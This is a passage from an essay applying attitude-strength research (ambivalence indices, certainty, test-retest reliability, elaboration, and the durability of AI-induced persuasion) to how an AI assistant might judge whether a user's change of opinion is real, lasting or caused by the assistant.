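In Zaller and Feldman's 1992 model, people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. So Chloe's answers may change because she is thinking of different things, not because she is guessing or finds the question vague. She might say 70 just after watching a film about factory farming, and 40 a month later after reading steak recipes. Miller and Peterson add that this can only happen to people with considerations on both sides. Someone who has only negative thoughts about meat will give much the same answer whichever thought comes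 first.

If Converse's explanation is right, the assistant should store neither of Chloe's numbers. If Achen's is right, it should ask her a clearer question, preferably more than once. If Zaller and Feldman's is right, it should record what she had been reading or discussing before each answer, especially anything the assistant had written.

Fazio rejects the more radical view that people construct all their attitudes on the spot, mainly because attitudes affect people even when they have no reason to construct them. In one experiment, objects that people had strong evaluations of distracted them more than other objects did while they searched a display for something else. The radical view also has a logical problem, because a person working out an opinion of a new car from its price and looks must already have some opinion about cheap cars or stylish ones.

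People improvise more when an attitude is less accessible. In a 1993 study that Fazio describes, Hodges and Wilson timed people's answers to a question about their attitude and later asked them to explain their reasons. People who had answered slowly tended to shift their attitudes towards the reasons they gave. People who had answered quickly shifted less, even though the two groups' reasons fitted their original attitudes equally well. So an assistant that asks Chloe to explain her view may change that view.

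### A will and a favourite snack

Suppose Dana cares a lot about who will inherit her house, but thinks about her will only once every few years. She can name her favourite crisps instantly, but would not mind if the shop stopped selling them. Her user record contains thirty shopping lists that include the crisps and one remark about the will. An assistant that ranked her attitudes by how often she mentioned them would put the crisps above the inheritance.

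In two studies, Krosnick asked people how important various political attitudes were to them and timed them as they reported those attitudes. They reported the important ones faster, even when he told them to give the first thing that came to mind. Dana's will is something of an exception, because very little in daily life reminds her of it, whereas the news reminds people of their political views all the time.

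She asks her assistant how inheritance tax works, then says that perhaps she should leave the house to her brother instead of her niece. Her attitude is important to her, which might help it resist influence, but it is not very accessible. She has to work out what she thinks, and what she has just read about tax is likely to affect the result. If the assistant asked for her reasons, she might talk herself further into the new view, as the slow answerers in Hodges and Wilson's study did.

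Caring about the will should also make Dana want to find out more and think it over, if she has the chance. The assistant would be sensible to raise the question again another day before helping her draft anything. It should not record the brother as her choice.

With the crisps, the assistant can safely rely on what comes to mind. Her choice will probably match her attitude, and if she starts asking for another brand, the assistant can update the list. Its most likely mistake is to conclude from thirty shopping lists that the crisps matter to her, and then interrupt her to ask whether a substitute is acceptable.

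### What could stand in for response time in a text chat

An assistant can measure importance by asking users, as political scientists do, but asking doesn't work for accessibility. Researchers have asked people how quickly an opinion came to mind and also timed their answers, and Miller and Peterson report that the two measures are unrelated. *Operative and meta-psychological manifestations of attitude accessibility* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2010) treats them as measures of two different things.

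The obvious substitute is the time a user takes to reply. Telephone researchers usually start the clock when the interviewer finishes the question, but some start it when the question begins. The only comparison Miller and Peterson knew of found no systematic difference between the two methods, so a somewhat crude timer can be good enough on the telephone. Reply time is a much worse measure in a chat, because it includes reading the assistant's message and typing a reply, and may include interruptions. A considered paragraph also takes longer to type than "no", however quickly the opinion came to mind. An assistant could reduce these problems by offering two buttons and comparing each reply with the user's usual speed, but it should tell the user that it is running this small experiment on them.

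Emotional language is a more promising clue, because it is already in the text. Rocklage and Fazio, in *Attitude accessibility as a function of emotionality*, used a list of adjectives that judges had rated for how positive and how emotional they were. "Delightful" and "smart" are about equally positive, but "delightful" scores 7.27 out of 9 for emotion and "smart" 2.89. In one study, 44 students chose adjectives to describe 41 things, such as roller coasters and traffic lights, then pressed a key as fast as they could to show whether they liked each one. Across four studies and more than 10,000 attitudes, people tended to respond faster to things they had described in emotional terms, particularly if they liked them.

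However, Rocklage and Fazio had people choose adjectives from a list rather than write their own. Some people call almost everything "amazing", so an assistant would have to compare a user's words with that user's normal style. It would also have to ignore adjectives the user had picked up from the assistant's last message.

How often a user mentions something is weaker evidence of a strong attitude than it seems. Repeating an evaluation makes it more accessible, but Dana's thirty shopping lists only name the crisps without evaluating them, much as people in the experiment Fazio describes only read out the word "holiday". An assistant that counts mentions should at least exclude those in which the user doesn't say what they think of the thing.

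An unsolicited opinion may be the closest match to Fazio's idea of an attitude that comes to mind by itself. If Dana asks for a curry recipe and adds "no coriander, it's disgusting", her evaluation has come up while she was trying to do something else. No study in this literature seems to have tested whether such remarks correlate with fast responses, so an assistant should treat them only as a hint that an attitude is accessible. Silence is an even poorer guide, since many people keep quiet about views that come to mind immediately, particularly when they suspect the other party disagrees.

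## Ambivalence and its interaction with certainty

Ben is ambivalent about giving up meat. He thinks it would be good for his heart but dreads the cooking, whereas a remark such as "no coriander, it's disgusting" contains only one reaction. Ambivalence tends to weaken an attitude. It also changes what an assistant can conclude from a user's certainty, since people can be certain of a mixed view and still change it.

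### Two ratings instead of one

A scale from bad to good makes people weigh their reactions against each other and records only the result, so a midpoint rating could mean either mixed feelings or indifference. In 1972 the psychologist Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two. People consider only what they like about something and rate how positive they are, then consider only what they dislike and rate how negative they are.

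People seem able to do this. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, had 100 German students read four adjectives about an imaginary fellow student, such as "humorous" or "deceitful", and rate the person in Kaplan's way. The difference between each student's two ratings correlated at 0.82 with an ordinary rating of how likeable the person was. So the two ratings give a good estimate of position while keeping the information that a single scale loses.

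To measure ambivalence, researchers combine the two ratings. The index that Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed in 1995 has largely replaced Kaplan's own:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the positive rating, N is the negative rating, and |P − N| is the size of the gap between them. As Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence*, explain, the first part measures how intense the reactions are and the second how far apart they are. Ambivalence is highest when both reactions are strong and equal. These are some scores for ratings from 0 to 6:

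| | Positive (P) | Negative (N) | Net score (P − N) | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chloe | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Someone with no reaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone strongly for and against | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Ana and Ben both chose 70 on the single scale and have the same net score, but the index distinguishes them. Ana and Chloe get the same index value because Chloe, who made up her answers, happened to pick the same numbers as Ana. To tell those two apart, an assistant would need evidence about another property, such as how readily Chloe's view comes to mind.

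If S is the stronger reaction and W the weaker one, the formula simplifies to (3W − S)/2. Adding a point to the weaker reaction therefore raises the score by 1.5, while adding one to the stronger reaction lowers it by 0.5. If Ben came to dread the cooking a little more and his negative rating rose from 3 to 4, his ambivalence would double from 1.5 to 3.

The index gives an indifferent person, who has no reaction at all, a score of 0. This is higher than Ana's −1.5, although it makes little sense to call that person more ambivalent than Ana. An assistant that kept both ratings would avoid this problem.

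Riketta compared six ambivalence formulas, which mostly ranked the students similarly. The Thompson index correlated most strongly with the students' own reports of mixed feelings and contradictory beliefs (0.62). It was more weakly related to the mix of good and bad adjectives they had read, which explained only 17% of the variation in the index. Scores for an even mix were not reliably higher than scores for a three-to-one mix, but with 20 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

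### Having mixed reactions and feeling torn

The index measures structural ambivalence, the presence of opposing reactions. Researchers measure felt ambivalence, the experience of conflict, by asking people how torn, mixed or undecided they feel. The correlations between the two ranged only from 0.36 to 0.52, lower than psychologists first assumed, even with formulas designed to predict felt ambivalence from people's reactions. In one such formula, which Priester and Petty (1996) developed in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, each additional conflicting reaction adds less to the feeling than the one before.

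Ng and two colleagues (2022) asked 136 students in Singapore about flu vaccination and found almost no correlation (0.09) between how mixed the students' reactions were and how conflicted they felt. The questions may partly explain this, since they included whether a yearly flu jab was "delightful" or "disgusting". Another possible reason is that the students read a message in favour of vaccination between the two measurements. Students with more mixed reactions did feel more conflicted if they had read a factual version, but not if they had read an emotional version about happy, excited people.

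Over five studies, Ng and colleagues found that mixed reactions were more likely to make people feel conflicted when a message's style suited its topic, with facts for a factual topic and emotion for an emotional one. In the two studies where they checked, this happened mainly when the message opposed the person's view. A well-matched message may make people's conflicting reactions easier to recall. That would fit earlier work by Newby-Clark and colleagues (2002), in which mixed reactions led to more felt conflict when both sides came readily to mind. So if Ben says he feels torn just after his assistant made a good case for steak, his answer partly reflects the assistant's message.

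People can also have mixed reactions without feeling very torn. Tormala and Rucker describe a study in which people learned that a man called Bob had helped someone who fell off a bike but had also pretended to be homeless to get a free meal. They felt less conflicted about Bob if the researchers had first warned them that he had both good and bad qualities.

Other people feel torn without having mixed reactions. Priester, Petty and Park (2007), in *Whence Univalent Ambivalence?*, attribute some of these cases to expecting bad news. In one of their experiments, people who learned one good thing about a new product felt more ambivalent than people who learned seven, because they were more likely to suspect it had faults they hadn't heard about. Tormala and Rucker add that people can feel torn when someone they like disagrees with them, or when they wish they had a different attitude. Ana may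 see only benefits in giving up meat and still feel torn because her best friend thinks it's silly.

The index also treats positive and negative reactions symmetrically, but the two affect felt ambivalence differently. In a 2017 experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, people read 12 traits of a stranger, in every proportion from all good to all bad. They felt most ambivalent at seven good traits and five bad ones. They also felt more ambivalent about a stranger with only bad traits than about one with only good traits, perhaps because people expect some good in everyone.

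An attitude can also be divided without either kind of ambivalence. In their 2020 studies of diet, smoking and exercise, Conner and colleagues compared what people believed about a behaviour with how they felt about it. People's overall attitudes predicted their behaviour less well when their beliefs and feelings were further apart, even if neither was negative. When the researchers tested this gap and ambivalence together, only the gap mattered. A user who is convinced that giving up meat is right but has no feelings about it would not count as ambivalent, yet may be less likely to follow through than a user whose feelings match that belief.

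### Being in two minds and being unsure

Being in two minds about something is different from being unsure about it. Someone who has compared two job offers for weeks may be quite certain that each has serious advantages. A person who has heard one good thing about a new restaurant, on the other hand, has a one-sided attitude but little reason to be certain of it. Ambivalent people do tend to be less certain, but the correlation was only −0.34 among the Florida voters whom Luttrell and colleagues studied. Tormala and Rucker cite experiments that changed people's certainty without changing their ambivalence.

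An assistant could easily misread the effects of felt ambivalence. People who feel torn often put off decisions and read relevant information more carefully. But they are also drawn to information that supports the side they lean towards, and they tend to avoid other information, apparently because it would make them feel more torn. Ben may therefore ask only for reasons to give up meat, which would make his chat history look like a committed vegetarian's.

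Ambivalence can be useful, so an assistant shouldn't necessarily try to reduce it. Tormala and Rucker review evidence that it makes people less prone to confirmation bias and more accurate in their judgements. It can also protect them from disappointment. In one set of studies, people who were unsure of achieving a goal, such as getting a job, became more ambivalent about it and felt less bad about themselves if they failed. A user's mixed feelings about a job the night before an interview may largely fade once the offer arrives.

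### Certainty as an amplifier

Psychologists used to assume that certainty strengthens any attitude. In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker called this the crystallization hypothesis. They proposed an amplification hypothesis instead, in which certainty strengthens an attitude's existing tendency to resist persuasion or give way. Certainty should therefore make one-sided attitudes, which tend to resist, harder to change, but make mixed attitudes, which tend to give way, easier to change.

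*An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Clarkson, 2009) summarizes three experiments that tested how ambivalence and certainty interact. In the first, people read either consistent information or a mixture of good and bad information about a stranger, from a source with high or low credibility. The mixture made people ambivalent, and the credible source made them more certain. Everyone then read a persuasive message about the stranger. People who were more certain changed their opinion less if their attitudes were one-sided, but more if their attitudes were mixed. A second experiment, with reviews of a new department store, gave the same result.

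These results might have another explanation, because a credible source could do more than raise certainty. For instance, it could make people take both the good and the bad information more seriously. The third experiment helps to rule this out because it influenced certainty with a separate task that had people think about confidence or doubt. Certainty brought people's intentions to shop at the store closer to their attitudes when the reviews had agreed, but moved them further apart when the reviews had conflicted. The experiment also indicated that people changed their opinions because they had thought about the message, so those who were certain but ambivalent were not just being careless.

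The people in these experiments had held their attitudes for only a few minutes and probably didn't care much about a stranger or a shop, whereas Ben has been eating meat all his life. Some evidence suggests that ambivalence also matters for attitudes people care about. Tormala and Rucker cite a 1989 survey study in which changes in question wording affected ambivalent people's answers more when they considered the issue important. Attitudes that people consider important are usually stable, but Ben's may not be if his feelings are mixed.

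Luttrell and colleagues suggest two reasons why certainty might make a mixed attitude less stable. First, different reactions come to mind on different days, and people who feel sure of their attitude trust whichever reaction they have at the time. Ben may be sure he should give up meat when he remembers his doctor's warning on Monday, and just as sure he shouldn't when he smells bacon on Friday. Second, certainty may make people more eager to resolve their conflict, so they keep thinking and reading until they settle on one side. Ben's move from 70 to 40 will probably reverse if he is only trusting his latest reaction, but it may last if he has resolved the conflict.

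### Ohio students and Florida voters

Luttrell, Petty and Briñol reported three studies in 2016 that tested whether certainty and ambivalence together predict how stable an attitude is. The participants were American college students, and the topics were organic food, alcohol and Mitt Romney, who was running for president at the time of the research. Students who were more certain changed their attitudes less, but only if those attitudes were fairly one-sided. Among students with quite mixed attitudes, the more certain ones changed more. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for measurement error, and it was similar for clarity and correctness.

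One might expect these attitudes to change. Students' drinking habits often shift in their first year at college, and the participants lived in Ohio, a swing state, during an election campaign. The researchers therefore turned to the Florida survey on abortion, whose voters averaged about 60 years old. About four months after first giving their position, 314 of them gave the same answer and 104 did not. Only 41 of the 104 switched between pro-choice and pro-life. The others moved to or from "neutral" or "don't know".

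The survey asked voters whether they sometimes had "mixed feelings and beliefs" about abortion, and separately whether they sometimes felt "torn" between the two sides. Luttrell and colleagues used the first answer to represent structural ambivalence and the second to represent felt ambivalence. They then ran a regression for each. In this table, a positive number means that people were more likely to change their answer:

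| | Using "mixed" | Using "torn" |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence, at average certainty | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Certainty, at average ambivalence | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Interaction of certainty and ambivalence | 0.15 | 0.02 (not significant) |

The interaction of 0.15 means that certainty stabilized people's answers less the more mixed their feelings were. Among voters with relatively unmixed feelings, each extra point of certainty on a five-point scale reduced the odds of a changed answer by about 31%. Among voters with relatively mixed feelings, each extra point raised the odds by about 13%, but this increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The Florida study therefore supports the claim that certainty does not stabilize a mixed attitude, but it does not confirm the student studies' stronger finding that certainty makes it less stable.

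People who felt torn were also more likely to change their answer, but this did not depend on how certain they were. That fits the idea that certainty makes people trust whichever reaction comes to mind, since people can have opposing reactions without being distressed by them. The contrast between "mixed" and "torn" is less clear than it looks in the table. Voters rated "torn" on a longer scale, which makes its coefficients smaller, and the margins of error of the two interactions overlap. However, Luttrell and colleagues found the same contrast when they reanalysed two of their student studies.

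The study has other limits. The researchers did not collect separate positive and negative ratings, so "structural ambivalence" here means that people said their feelings were mixed. They also measured certainty without manipulating it, and the voters who were certain may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most people's views on abortion are stable, which left few changes to explain and would have made a small reversal hard to detect. The survey also can't show whether a voter who gave a new answer had formed a new attitude or was expressing the other side of the same mixed attitude.

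### When a user sounds sure

If Ben tells his assistant, "I've gone back and forth on this for months, and I'm definitely giving up meat," an assistant that recorded only his certainty would predict that the decision will last. But if he still has strong reactions both for and against giving up meat, "definitely" is weak evidence of what he will want in four months. The same word from Ana would be much better evidence if she doesn't have such mixed reactions.

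The absence of a confident tone doesn't show much either. In experiments by Rucker and Dubois, which appear alongside Tormala and Clarkson's, each person in a chain of four read a message about a hotel and wrote their own for the next person. The messages stayed about as favourable or unfavourable as they began, but signs of the writer's certainty faded. People passed on more of their certainty if they had just done a crossword containing words about certainty or doubt. Otherwise they seem not to think of mentioning it. "I'd like to eat less meat" could therefore come from someone who has no doubts at all.

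An assistant could instead ask Kaplan's two questions in ordinary language: what appeals to Ben about giving up meat, and what puts him off? If he has a lot to say about both, the assistant should help him with his plan but not assume his decision is final. It could find him a week of meatless dinners and still keep his favourite stew in his saved recipes.

Answering these questions may leave Ben less comfortable with his decision, because people with mixed reactions tend to feel more torn when they have both sides in mind at once. The questions don't seem worth asking if he only wants a recipe for tonight, but they probably are if he is about to pay for a year of vegetarian meal deliveries.

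## Telling lasting change from noise and from temporary change

Ana, Ben and Chloe each answered 70 and then, a month later, 40. People whose attitudes haven't moved at all also give different answers on different days, so the two numbers don't show that anyone changed their mind. Researchers who study survey answers usually start from a simple model:

answer = attitude + error

The error is whatever pushes a single answer above or below the person's attitude, such as a vague question or a careless click. Chloe may not have much of an attitude for the error to add to, but the model fits Ana and Ben well enough.

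### Why researchers ask three times

Suppose researchers ask a thousand people the same question twice, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.6. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same place relative to everyone else. Perhaps people's attitudes stayed put and the question measures them badly. Or perhaps the question works perfectly and the attitudes moved. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, explains why two rounds of answers can't settle this. The correlation is a product of two unknown quantities:

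r12 = reliability × stability

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from their attitudes rather than from error. Stability is the correlation between people's attitudes at the two times, with error removed.

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third round solves the problem. If r12 is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on, then:

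reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from round 1 to round 2 = r13 / r23

This works because error starts afresh each time, whereas real change accumulates. Error lowers the correlation between rounds 1 and 3 no more than it lowers the others. Real change lowers it further, because attitudes have had two intervals in which to move. In this table r12 and r23 are both 0.6, and only r13 varies:

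| r13 | Reliability | Stability over one interval | Why answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Only error |
| 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.90 | Mostly error |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Only real change |

In the middle row, 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.54 gives a reliability of 0.67, and 0.54 / 0.6 gives a stability of 0.9. A third of the variation in answers is therefore error, and the ranking of people by their underlying attitudes has hardly changed.

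Valera gives an example close to the bottom row. In the Philippines, 74 adults took a test on natural family planning before a training course, straight after it and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59, but Heise's method gave a reliability of 0.98 and a stability of 0.60. The correlation was low because the course had taught some people more than others, not because the test was poor.

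Answers to general surveys look more like the middle row. Hout and Hastings applied the method to answers from people interviewed three times, two years apart, for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) uses their estimates for 121 questions, about two thirds of which had a two-year stability of at least 0.92.

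The same paper compares these estimates with answers that a different group of people gave twice, two weeks apart. On 108 of 131 questions, the two-week correlation was higher than the question's estimated reliability. This shouldn't happen under the model, where the correlation is reliability multiplied by stability, and stability is at most 1. People may have remembered their first answers, or answering online may have reduced error. If memory is the reason, an assistant that asks Ana the same question again tomorrow will partly be testing her memory.

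### What the three-wave method misses

Heise assumed that a question is equally reliable each time, that errors in different rounds are unrelated, and that a person's next attitude depends only on the present one. Wiley and Wiley relaxed the first assumption in 1970 by assuming that the amount of error stays the same, even if reliability changes. The last assumption is harder to avoid. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) shows that slight departures from it can badly distort the estimated reliability. The estimates also vary a lot from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. When Valera applied the method to 30 school students' attitudes to the environment, one stability estimate was 1.26, which is impossible for a correlation.

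Someone like Ben violates the last assumption. If his attitude goes from 70 to 40 and back to 70, the third value depends on the first rather than the second. The swing was real, but it does not show up in the correlation between rounds 1 and 3, so the method counts it as error. The method separates lasting change from everything else, so it can't distinguish a fragile change that reverses before the next round from noise.

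Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. If an assistant moved every user down by ten points, they would keep their places relative to one another and the estimated stability would be 1. To detect such a shift, researchers have to compare users' average position with that of similar people who didn't talk to the assistant.

### One user's fall from 70 to 40

These correlations describe groups, but Ana's assistant has only two answers from one person, so it has to estimate the error from other people's answers. Suppose the typical error is 12 points per answer, roughly what a reliability of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 21 across users would give. A difference between two answers contains two errors, so its standard error is √2 × 12, or about 17 points. Ana's 30-point fall is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. People whose attitudes hadn't moved would give answers at least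 this far apart about 8% of the time.

The fall is therefore only suggestive. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) uses the same ratio, under the name Reliable Change Index, and counts a person as changed only if it exceeds 1.96. Ana would have to fall by more than 33 points to meet that standard. Even in the study's control group, who had chatted with an AI about subjects such as firefighters or cats and dogs and had no obvious reason to change, 7% exceeded this cutoff in one direction or the other. If an assistant rechecked a thousand unchanged opinions like Ana's, about 77 would seem to have moved by 30 points or more.

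The error won't be 12 points for everyone. If Chloe's is 20, her fall is only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. If Ana's is 5, her fall is 4.2 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Certainty and accessibility could help estimate each user's error, because people who know what they think should give steadier answers.

An assistant also has to be careful about which remarks it uses as a starting point. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, asked 375 people how strongly they believed 16 myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, and then focused on the one each person believed most. Some of them then chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Among those in this group who completed every survey, average belief in the chosen myth was 89 out of 100 before the chat, 85 just after it and 75 two months later, although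 the researchers had not tried to correct it. Part of the reason is probably that error tends to have raised a person's highest rating out of 16, so the next rating is usually lower. Similarly, an assistant that saves the most emphatic thing a user has said about meat should expect the next remark to be milder.

Asking more questions reduces the error. If Ana answered two differently worded questions each time, and their errors were independent, the standard error of the change would drop from 17 points to 12 and her fall would be 2.5 standard errors. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) describes a simulation with college students' survey answers in which averaging 25 items raised reliability to about 0.8, but few users would be willing to answer 25 questions about meat.

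Waiting and asking once more may be more practical. If Ana's third answer is 42, the average of her two later answers is 29 points below the first, or about 2.0 standard errors. If it is 68, her 40 was either noise or a real change that has already reversed. The assistant can't tell which, but either way it would have been wrong to start suggesting steak.

### Thinking a message through

If Ana's attitude has really changed, the next question is whether the change will last. The most influential account of this is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo set out in 1986. Elaboration means thinking about a message and adding thoughts of one's own.

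*Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes an early experiment in which students read a proposal for a new exam policy. Students who believed the policy would start the following year, and so affect them, were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, and the source's expertise made no difference. Students who believed it would start in ten years went by the source's expertise and ignored the quality of the arguments.

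People can reach the same position by either route, but according to the model, a change they have thought through should last longer, resist attack better and guide behaviour more. A plausible reason is that someone who has thought about a message has connected it to other things they know, and any of these can bring the new view back to mind. Someone who merely trusted an expert has little else to support the view once they forget who the expert was.

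Good experimental evidence supports this. Cárdaba and colleagues (2013), whose work Briñol and Petty summarize, gave people strong arguments in favour of a minority group and varied how able and motivated they were to think about the arguments. Even where prejudice fell equally among those who thought more and those who thought less, the reduction lasted longer in those who had thought more, and it better resisted a later attempt to reverse it.

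The evidence from conversations with AI is less clear. Corbett and Tangen expected a conversation to make people think harder about their favourite myth than a textbook passage would, and so change their beliefs for longer. Ten days later, people who had discussed the myth with an AI believed it 12 points less than people who had read the passage. After two months the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically reliable. They suggest that the conversation may simply have made the correction easy to follow, which is convincing at the time but doesn't require much thought. I would not read much into the smaller gap by itself, since each estimate is well within the other's margin of error.

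*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of political persuasion, is harder to reconcile with the model. AI systems and human persuaders argued for British policies. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. This suggests that sheer quantity impressed people. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', but months later the AI had kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%. The study is a weak test of the model, because it didn't vary how much people thought, and the humans' remaining effect was too close to zero for the 5% figure to mean much.

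An assistant can at least look for signs of elaboration in what Ana writes. "Two of those iron studies only looked at athletes, but the third one worries me" is better evidence of a lasting change than "OK, you've convinced me".

### How long people keep a change that an AI produced

Several research teams have contacted people again after a conversation with an AI and compared them with a control group, so random errors should largely cancel out.

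In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed political issues with models that were trying to persuade them. Corbett and Tangen also recount a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which more than two thousand people talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed.

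| Study | What changed | Effect at first | Effect later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards Republicans, 0 to 100 | 9.75 points | 1.03 points (not significant) | 1 week |
| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility, 1 to 7 | 0.19 points | 0.19 points | 2 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political attitudes | Full effect of GPT-4o | 36% to 42% of it | 1 month |
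| Corbett and Tangen | Belief in a myth, 0 to 100 | 37 points | 20 points | 2 months |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | About 20% less belief | Still present | 2 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy attitudes, 0 to 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months (median 10) |

The two Hackenburg studies are the easiest to compare because both concern political attitudes in Britain. If 40% of the effect remained after one month and people kept losing the same share every month, about 1% would remain after five months and almost none after ten. The later study found that 14% remained. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes early and that what remains after the first weeks fades slowly.

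Warmth towards Republicans had almost gone after a week, while doubts about conspiracy theories lasted for two months, so time can't explain the difference. A person who has learned that a particular claim is false may not come across it again for some time, whereas a Democrat reads about Republicans every day. Lira Luttges and colleagues expected the warmth to fade for much this reason. How much of it was lost depends on the analysis. Many participants gave ratings at or near zero after a week, which makes averages misleading. When the researchers compared participants' ranks instead, about 21% of the effect remained.

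The humility result differs from the others. Mahjabin and Baten had people spend 12 minutes discussing the limits of their own knowledge with an AI that kept its messages short and asked a question each time. Participants had to come up with their own examples, an effort that should make a change last. But the questionnaire then asked whether they reconsider their opinions when they see new evidence, which the AI had just encouraged them to do. They may have learned which answer sounds good and remembered it two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten cite evidence that such scales are not unduly prone to this problem, but they didn't test whether anyone behaved more humbly.

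An effect can also shrink without anyone going back to their old view. Among Corbett and Tangen's participants who completed every survey, the gap between the AI group and the control group narrowed from 33 points to 18. The AI group's belief in the myth rose only 5 points, from 52 to 57. The other 10 points came from the control group, whose belief fell although nobody had argued with them.

### Who keeps the change

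An average change that shrinks from 12.9 points to 1.9 could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their change, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest went back to where they started. An assistant would treat Ana very differently in the two cases. Measuring certainty and importance before the conversation might help predict which people keep a change.

Researchers have mostly not done this. Mahjabin and Baten measured personality beforehand but neither certainty nor importance. Corbett and Tangen asked about confidence only after the conversation, and they asked how confident people were that they understood the topic. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded people's positions and their written reasons. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant characteristics affected the AI's lead over human persuaders, and only prior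 position and knowledge of the issue reliably did. That test measured the effect straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whose attitudes stayed changed.

Extremity is the only strength property with relevant results. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' study, the warmth that lasted was mostly among the more extreme partisans, which is surprising because we would expect their attitudes to be the hardest to shift for long. However, the planned test of the difference between more and less extreme people was not significant, so the pattern may be due to chance.

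These studies also don't show what happens when people talk to the same assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. A change that would fade after one conversation might last as long as the assistant keeps bringing the subject up, and the user's answers would then look stable. To find out whether the new view would last without reminders, the assistant would have to avoid the subject for a few weeks.

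### Changed minds and changed behaviour

A strong attitude also guides what people do, so an assistant might look at Ana's shopping to see whether she has really changed her mind. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions, such as one against the suffering of mother pigs on farms. In the second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

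The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, and neither correlation was statistically different from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst for getting them to sign.

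These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individual people, so a person's attitude could still be related to whether they signed. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only eight strategies. A correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. In a more informative exploratory analysis of who responded, attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues measured that prior support but not how certain people were of it or how important it was to them.

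Ana could therefore change what she eats without changing her mind. If her attitude stays at 70 but her assistant helps her plan a week of dinners, she may give up meat because the plan makes it easier to act on her view. Ben's attitude could fall to 40 while he goes on cooking as before. An assistant that inferred changes in attitude only from changes in shopping would be wrong about both of them.

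Changes in behaviour can be temporary too. In the 2026 study with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect. Unlike a donation or a signature, giving up meat takes a new decision at every meal, so a week of lentils in Ana's shopping history is only modest evidence of what she will buy in the spring.

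## When a change of attitude counts as induced

Suppose Ana's assistant has waited a few weeks, asked her about meat again and found her still at 40. Her attitude has probably changed, and the change may well last. Whether the assistant induced it depends on what she would think now if the assistant had not acted as it did:

induced change = her position now − the position she would hold now without the assistant's influence

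This compares two versions of the present, whereas subtracting 70 from 40 compares the present with the past. The results can differ because people also change their minds for other reasons. In these invented examples, the assistant caused most of Ana's fall and none of Ben's:

| | A month ago | Now | Now, without the assistant's influence | Induced change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 40 | 65 | −25 |
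| Ben | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Chloe | 70 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Dana | 80 | 80 | 60 | +20 |

Dana's position has stayed the same only because her assistant talked her out of doubts that would have moved it to 60. An assistant that checked only for changes would miss this influence.

Nobody can observe what a user would think now without the assistant's influence, because the same person can't both use the assistant and go without it over the same period. Experiments with a control group can estimate an assistant's average effect, but not how much it influenced any one person.

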